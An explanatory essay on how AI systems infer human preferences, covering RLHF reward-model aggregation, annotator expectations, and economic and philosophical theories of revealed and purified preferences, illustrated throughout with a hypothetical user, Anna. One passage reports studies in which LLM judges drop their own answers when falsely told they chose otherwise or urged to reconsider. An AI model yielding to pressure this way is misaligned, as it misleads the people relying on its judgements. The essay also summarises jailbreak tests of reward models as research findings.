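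When every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. This ranking can put an answer first even when most annotators prefer a different one. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short list to an explanation and an explanation to a joke, while the other 40% prefer the explanation to the joke and the joke to the list. The list beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it averages 60%. The explanation gets 40% against the list and 100% against the joke, so it averages 70% and ranks first. If the developer had left out the joke, the list would have ranked first.

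Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This problem differs from non-attitudes because each label may accurately record what one person wanted.

They tested the problem on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves together, with nothing in the combined data to indicate which question the annotator had been answering. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model.

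Their remedy is to estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score, and judge answers by the low end of the range. A helpful but dangerous answer has a wide range, so it rates poorly. The better of two versions reduced the jailbreak figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### What annotators expect of the model

Anna's labels may also depend on what she thinks the model can do. When comparing two plans for repairing her computer, she might prefer the ambitious one if she trusts the chatbot to guide her through all twelve steps, and the modest one if she expects it to fail at step five. Her preference for a working computer is the same in both cases. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with self-driving cars.

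Participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video.

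The researchers excluded many participants for failing quality checks, which left 46 people per group, and analyzed only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. The analysis is modest evidence that expectations influence labels, and it gives little indication of how large the effect would be for chatbot answers.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels that assumed perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, and labels that assumed the right amount of randomness led to −7.36. The accurate assumption was generally better, but when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did best, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47.

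### Evidence for the remedies

Researchers have proposed many ways to collect better labels or use them more effectively. The papers discussed here test some of these methods on reward models or in simulations, but none shows that its method improves a trained language model.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | Repeats show how steady labels are | The labels only |
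| Offer ties or separate slight preferences from clear ones | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only clear preferences, but reports no comparison with a model that also used slight ones | A reward model, without a comparison |
| State and record the criterion | Mixing two criteria raised the jailbreak figure from 4% to 25%, but helpfulness accuracy was also much higher | Reward models |
| Ask annotators to deliberate | Wu proposes this but doesn't test it | Nothing |
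| Estimate a range of values | The jailbreak figure fell from 25% to 13% | A reward model |
| Show annotators what the model can do | Accurate beliefs generally gave better results | A simulated agent on a grid |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a $5,000 job, repeating 5% would add $250. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person, but that is too few to measure any one person's consistency precisely. If an annotator's true rate of self-agreement is 68%, the rate measured over 20 repeats has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, so their answers could easily look random. Repeats are more useful for finding kinds of question that hardly anyone answers consistently. They can't detect a stable misunderstanding, such as an annotator always taking "helpful" to mean "detailed".

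A "no preference" button would let Anna avoid inventing an answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18% of the judgements that passed quality checks were ties. The researchers also excluded slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which then predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices. They don't report training it with the slight preferences included, so it's unclear whether excluding them helped. Excluding them might even do harm, because close calls contain the fine distinctions that Wu's reward models depended on.

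Stated criteria have better support, because the jailbreak results show that a reward model can go wrong when its training data doesn't specify the criterion behind each label. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and completeness, but someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

Wu recommends that annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which might make their labels more consistent. But the jam study suggested that having to give reasons can change what people like.

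Developers can also replace the annotators with language models. Wu tested fifteen as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, by falsely but calmly telling them that they had picked the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could reread their own reasoning. When Wu had the judges give only a letter as their initial answer, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu correctly told the judges what they had picked but urged them to reconsider, the thirteen models with a clean test gave in at a median rate of 91%. Such judges may be steadier than Anna as long as nobody argues with them, but that doesn't show that they share her preferences.

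A fair test of any of these remedies would give two teams the same budget, since every repeated item or minute of deliberation means fewer new comparisons. Each team would train a language model on the labels it collected. People would then use both models for a few weeks before saying which had served them better, because quick comparisons could reward the same habits the remedy was meant to remove.

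## What an inferred preference can be taken to mean

People who have used an AI model for a few weeks can judge how well it served them, but their judgment may match neither what they said they wanted nor what they did. Suppose Anna's phone has an assistant that suggests how to spend the evening and can block apps if she agrees. She tells it that she values reading far more than watching short videos. Over the next 30 free evenings, she reads on 6 and watches videos on 24. Each morning she rates the previous evening out of 10, and her ratings average 7 for both reading and video evenings.

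Anna's statement favours books, her choices favour videos, and her ratings favour neither. The ratings are hard to interpret because Anna decides when to read, and she may read only when she is rested. If she would have rated reading at 5 on the 24 evenings when she watched videos, reading every evening would have lowered her average to 5.4. The assistant could check this by tossing a coin each evening to decide what to suggest. This would make her ratings easier to interpret, but it would not show how much a rating should count against a stated wish.

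Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether all this evidence points to one underlying preference, and therefore about what the assistant should do at nine o'clock.

### A preference beneath the mistakes

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that behaviour can reveal a preference even when the person fails to act on it. They begin with a case where what the person wants is obvious, so her choices reveal her beliefs. After seeing a coin land heads three times, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails she does the reverse, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. She presumably wants money, so she must believe that the other side of the coin is due.

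Once the observer knows about this mistake, he can use it to learn her tastes. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She expects tails, so she has given up a piece of fruit to get oranges. An observer who assumed she makes no mistakes would have to suppose that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, and couldn't tell whether she prefers oranges to apples.

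The assistant could ask Anna to bet on her own behaviour by offering her 10p on Monday if she correctly predicts what she will do on Thursday evening. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, discuss someone who always bets that she will exercise, always watches television instead, and would rather commit in advance to exercising. They conclude that she wants to exercise and overestimates her self-control. If Anna did the same with books and videos, the assistant should offer to block the videos.

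But Anna does read on one evening in five, which makes her bet harder to interpret. She might bet on the book to give herself a reason to read, even if she doesn't expect to read. Köszegi and Rabin admit that they have found no way to measure a person's beliefs when their behaviour is unpredictable like this.

Their general approach, modeling both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions, is nonetheless becoming more common, according to *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024).

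### Two mistakes with opposite remedies

Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be hard to tell which choice was the mistake. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics and then asks for them. If she failed to imagine the pain, her later choice is better for her. If she wanted a natural birth but lacked the self-control to go through with it, her earlier choice is better.

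Similarly, Anna may forget in the morning how tired she will be at nine, in which case the videos suit her and the assistant should leave her alone. Or she may give in to whatever is easiest, in which case the assistant should offer to block the videos.

It could distinguish these explanations by asking her about next Thursday both when she is rested and when she is tired. If she names the book when rested and the videos when tired, she is projecting her current state onto Thursday. Köszegi and Rabin know of no self-control problem that would make her plans depend on how she feels today but not on how she will feel on Thursday. If she names the book in both states, poor self-control becomes the better explanation. In a 2002 experiment that Köszegi and Rabin cite, long-term heroin users showed the first pattern, paying more for a future dose of a heroin substitute if they were craving when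 they decided.

To turn this into advice, the assistant has to assume that Anna judges some states correctly. Köszegi and Rabin suggest that a hungry person knows what food is worth to someone who is hungry, so perhaps tired Anna knows what suits tired people. Someone who thinks tiredness impairs her judgement would disagree.

One objection is that the economist adds his own values through assumptions like this. Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists who assume perfect rationality also add their own values. Someone could be happiest when painful death is her only option and still choose cake whenever she has a choice. Her choices could never rule this out, because she always has an alternative when she chooses. A less absurd version might apply to Anna. She may be happiest on evenings without a phone in the house, yet never send it away because that would mean admitting she can't resist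 it.

### Would unlimited data help?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

With such a table, the assistant could predict every one of Anna's evenings. But a perfect imitation of Anna would also watch videos on 24 evenings out of 30. To choose better than she does, the assistant needs to know which of those evenings were mistakes, and it can't learn that by predicting her more accurately. Christiano therefore treats modelling her mistakes as the main part of the problem, and he doubts that this would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely.

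He grants that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Researchers have also made these models more realistic. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who alternate between searching for a plan and acting on it, so its method can infer goals from failed attempts. It might recognise from an open book that Anna had set out to read. But the mistakes it models are in planning, so it helps less when Anna doesn't know whether she wants to read.

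Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some theory of Anna's mistakes fits anything she does, so no behaviour could refute the bare claim that she has a true preference. Specific theories are easier to test. If the assistant decides that she overestimates her self-control, and her next twenty bets don't fit that theory, it should drop it. The general claim would also become less plausible if she kept giving conflicting answers when she was rested, informed and in no hurry. Christiano suspects that we may eventually learn from cognitive science that the question was not well defined.

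### The inner rational agent

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that a preference inferred from inconsistent choices often can't be taken as the person's true preference. Preference purification, a term the paper takes from Hausman, means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In one experiment the paper discusses, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug wanted $7.12 for it. Even if this gap is irrational, it doesn't show which price is wrong.

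According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. To test this picture, they imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They ask whether SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has unlimited information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control, would choose the same food however it was displayed.

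They see no reason why he must. If Anna had the same powers, she would know exactly what each book would teach her and how much each video would relax her, and she could put down the phone at any moment. She would still have to weigh learning against relaxation. If her reasons didn't settle the matter, she could pick whichever was closer without any error in reasoning, and the assistant would have no hidden ranking to discover.

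Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. If Anna pays £12 a month for a video service she could get for £8, the assistant can safely tell her so.

They also accept that a planner may need to tidy up inconsistent data, which they call regularisation. An economic model that assigns every job seeker one home needs a rule for people with two, but nobody thinks the rule determines which home is the true one. An assistant that needs numbers to plan Anna's week could likewise score the two kinds of evening equally, but it shouldn't tell her that it has found out what she really wants.

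Sugden has proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without referring to preferences. An assistant that followed this idea would keep the book and the videos within easy reach and open whichever Anna asked for. The idea is harder to apply if she asks the assistant in the morning to block the videos and at nine to unblock them, because each request concerns her opportunities and the assistant can't fully respect both.

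### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that an economist can identify some purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that he would prefer the fruit.

Infante and colleagues answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he's at the mirror and isn't hungry. If he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to eat the fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

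Anna's case is harder for Hausman than Joe's, since she rates her video evenings as highly as her reading evenings and so shows no sign of regret. She says she values reading more, but she can believe that and still think she has read enough this week.

Another philosophical reply defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes became consistent with as few changes as possible. This definition avoids any claim about a hidden reasoning process. But suppose Anna intends to become well read, believes that she must read every evening to do so, and intends to watch videos tonight. She could become consistent by changing either intention or by revising her belief to allow one evening off. Unless one of these changes is clearly smaller than the others, the assistant can't use the definition to choose among them.

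Infante and colleagues seem right that there is no general reason to expect a complete ranking to underlie people's choices. Their argument is less convincing against specific claims about mistakes. If Anna means to watch for only ten minutes, loses track of time and is annoyed when she sees that it's midnight, the assistant can call that a mistake without determining how much she values reading.

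Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving many people rest, information and time, and then asking them to choose in differently arranged settings. The case for underlying preferences would be stronger if their choices converged and stayed the same for months, and weaker if the choices still varied with the arrangement.

### Keeping what survives every setting

The assistant could rely only on Anna's choices that don't conflict, rather than decide which of her choices are right. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking x above y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect the person's choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to her welfare.

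Suppose the assistant records Anna's choices between a book, videos and work email:

| When and where she chooses | Book or videos | Book or email | Videos or email |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning, for that evening | Book | Book | Videos |
| At nine, with the phone in another room | Book | Book | Videos |
| At nine, with the phone in her hand | Videos | Book | Videos |

The book and the videos both rank above email, so the assistant shouldn't suggest email when either is available. But it can't rank the book against the videos, because the person chooses each over the other in some setting. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion leaves some pairs of options unranked. They prove that under weak assumptions the rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

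The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether Anna's assistant should rank the book above the videos. Bernheim and Rangel reply that a planner can refine it by discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention, understanding or ability to do what she intended. But someone must first decide which of Anna's choices to trust. The book ranks higher if the assistant discards the choices she made with the phone in her hand, and the videos rank higher if it instead discards those she made away from the phone, on the grounds that she had forgotten how tiring the day would be.

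Somebody must also decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who pointed out that decision theory doesn't determine when two options are the same. "Videos without getting up" and "videos after fetching the phone" may be different options, in which case Anna isn't inconsistent.

Momentary noise also causes a problem if the assistant applies "never" literally. Suppose the book is worth 3 more to her than email and beta is 1. She picks email about 5% of the time, so the chance that she never picks it in 100 choices is below 1%. One slip removes the ranking, so the assistant would end up with fewer rankings as it collected more data. It could ignore rare reversals, but it would then need a choice model to decide which were slips.

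New choices can always remove a ranking, but they can't show that following the remaining ones would be good for Anna. If she takes the bright flat in every setting and then sleeps badly, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion still ranks that flat first. They designed it to respect choices, and it does that well. Evidence that people are often unhappy with what they consistently choose would count against using it to measure well-being.

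### Which influences would she disown?

Stuart Armstrong would let Anna help decide which of her choices to discount. His proposal in *Learning (meta-)preferences* starts from her revealed preferences and corrects them using her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how she decides. For example, she may want her decisions to be free of prejudice or worry, or to be consistent over time. An influence counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level.

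Suppose Anna says she resents the next video starting by itself, but thinks tiredness is a good reason to watch something undemanding. The assistant turns off autoplay and does nothing about her tiredness. If she then watches videos on 15 evenings out of 30, down from 24, it can attribute the nine-evening drop to autoplay and treat the remaining 15 as choices she endorses. It wouldn't push her to read every night, despite what she told it at the start.

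People sometimes have good reasons to break their own rules. Most would agree that a choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on a third. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy lets the largest slice affect her choice, and she would defend doing so. Armstrong therefore also allows for judgements about meta-preferences, stopping after a few levels.

In later work he has proposed building on *partial preferences*, the small comparisons people make in their heads between imagined situations. On the bus, Anna might think it would be nice to finish her novel tonight, but at nine she might feel she can't face a long chapter. An observer would collect many of these preferences and use her meta-preferences to help decide how much each should count.

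The argument about Joe at the mirror also applies here, because Anna may disown autoplay at breakfast and be glad of it at midnight. She might also disown the videos only because her friends look down on them. Armstrong gives priority to higher-level judgements for simplicity, but admits that it isn't clear how to weigh them. He also worries that an AI system could influence people's meta-preferences through the questions it asks. He suggests using behaviour from a period the system can no longer affect, such as the past year, though few people comment much on their own biases in a year.

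His best reply is that he wants a preference that is adequate for human survival and flourishing and stays close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about, rather than a uniquely true one. The assistant could test how firm Anna's meta-preferences are by asking about autoplay at different hours and in different words. If her answer kept changing, the assistant would have no stable meta-preference to use. If most people's answers changed like this for most influences, the approach would be in serious doubt.

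### What Anna means by reading

So far the assistant has taken the meaning of "reading" for granted. John Wentworth argued in a 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*, that people value things in their own models of the world, and that these may not match anything an observer measures. Anna may value getting lost in a story, or becoming someone who understands history, but she probably doesn't value minutes spent with a book open. The assistant records page turns, so it has to translate what she values into something it can observe. If it translates badly, it could fill her evenings with thrillers she skims and count this as a success.

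Some inferred preferences may depend on something that doesn't exist. Suppose Anna values reading because she believes it strengthens a general power of concentration, but there is no such power for the assistant to increase. The assistant could tell her what the evidence shows and ask what she wants now, but it can't work out her new answer just by correcting the false belief.

The assistant can ask her what she means, which works for familiar cases, but she may never have considered whether an audiobook at double speed counts. The assistant can test its translation by predicting her verdict on new cases like this one and then asking her. Repeated wrong predictions would show that it had misunderstood her. Correct predictions would suggest that it had understood her, at least for cases she understands well enough to judge.

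### Helping without a ranking

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target of alignment at all. They argue that people build preferences from their values, and that a single utility function loses much of what those values mean. Some values may also have no common scale. For example, Anna can care about both learning and rest even if no number of restful evenings equals a good book.

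They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant might remind Anna about her novel if she has asked for reminders, answer honestly if she asks how she has spent the month, and open the videos when she wants them. A reading coach she had hired could reasonably be more insistent. The system could fill either role without first ranking her evenings.

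This approach still requires a good assistant to work out what Anna wants, so a critic could say that it only moves the problem. But the assistant can often manage with much less than a full ranking. For example, Anna can tell it whether she wants a reminder tonight. The harder objection is that the people who negotiate the standards may have unequal power. A video company might agree to a standard under which the assistant never mentions the time.

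A standard is a rule about how to treat Anna, so no observation of her could refute it the way her bets could refute a theory of her mistakes. Evidence can still count against adopting a standard. For example, developers could give similar people assistants with different standards for a year, then compare how many felt helped, nagged or neglected, and how many had turned the reminders off.
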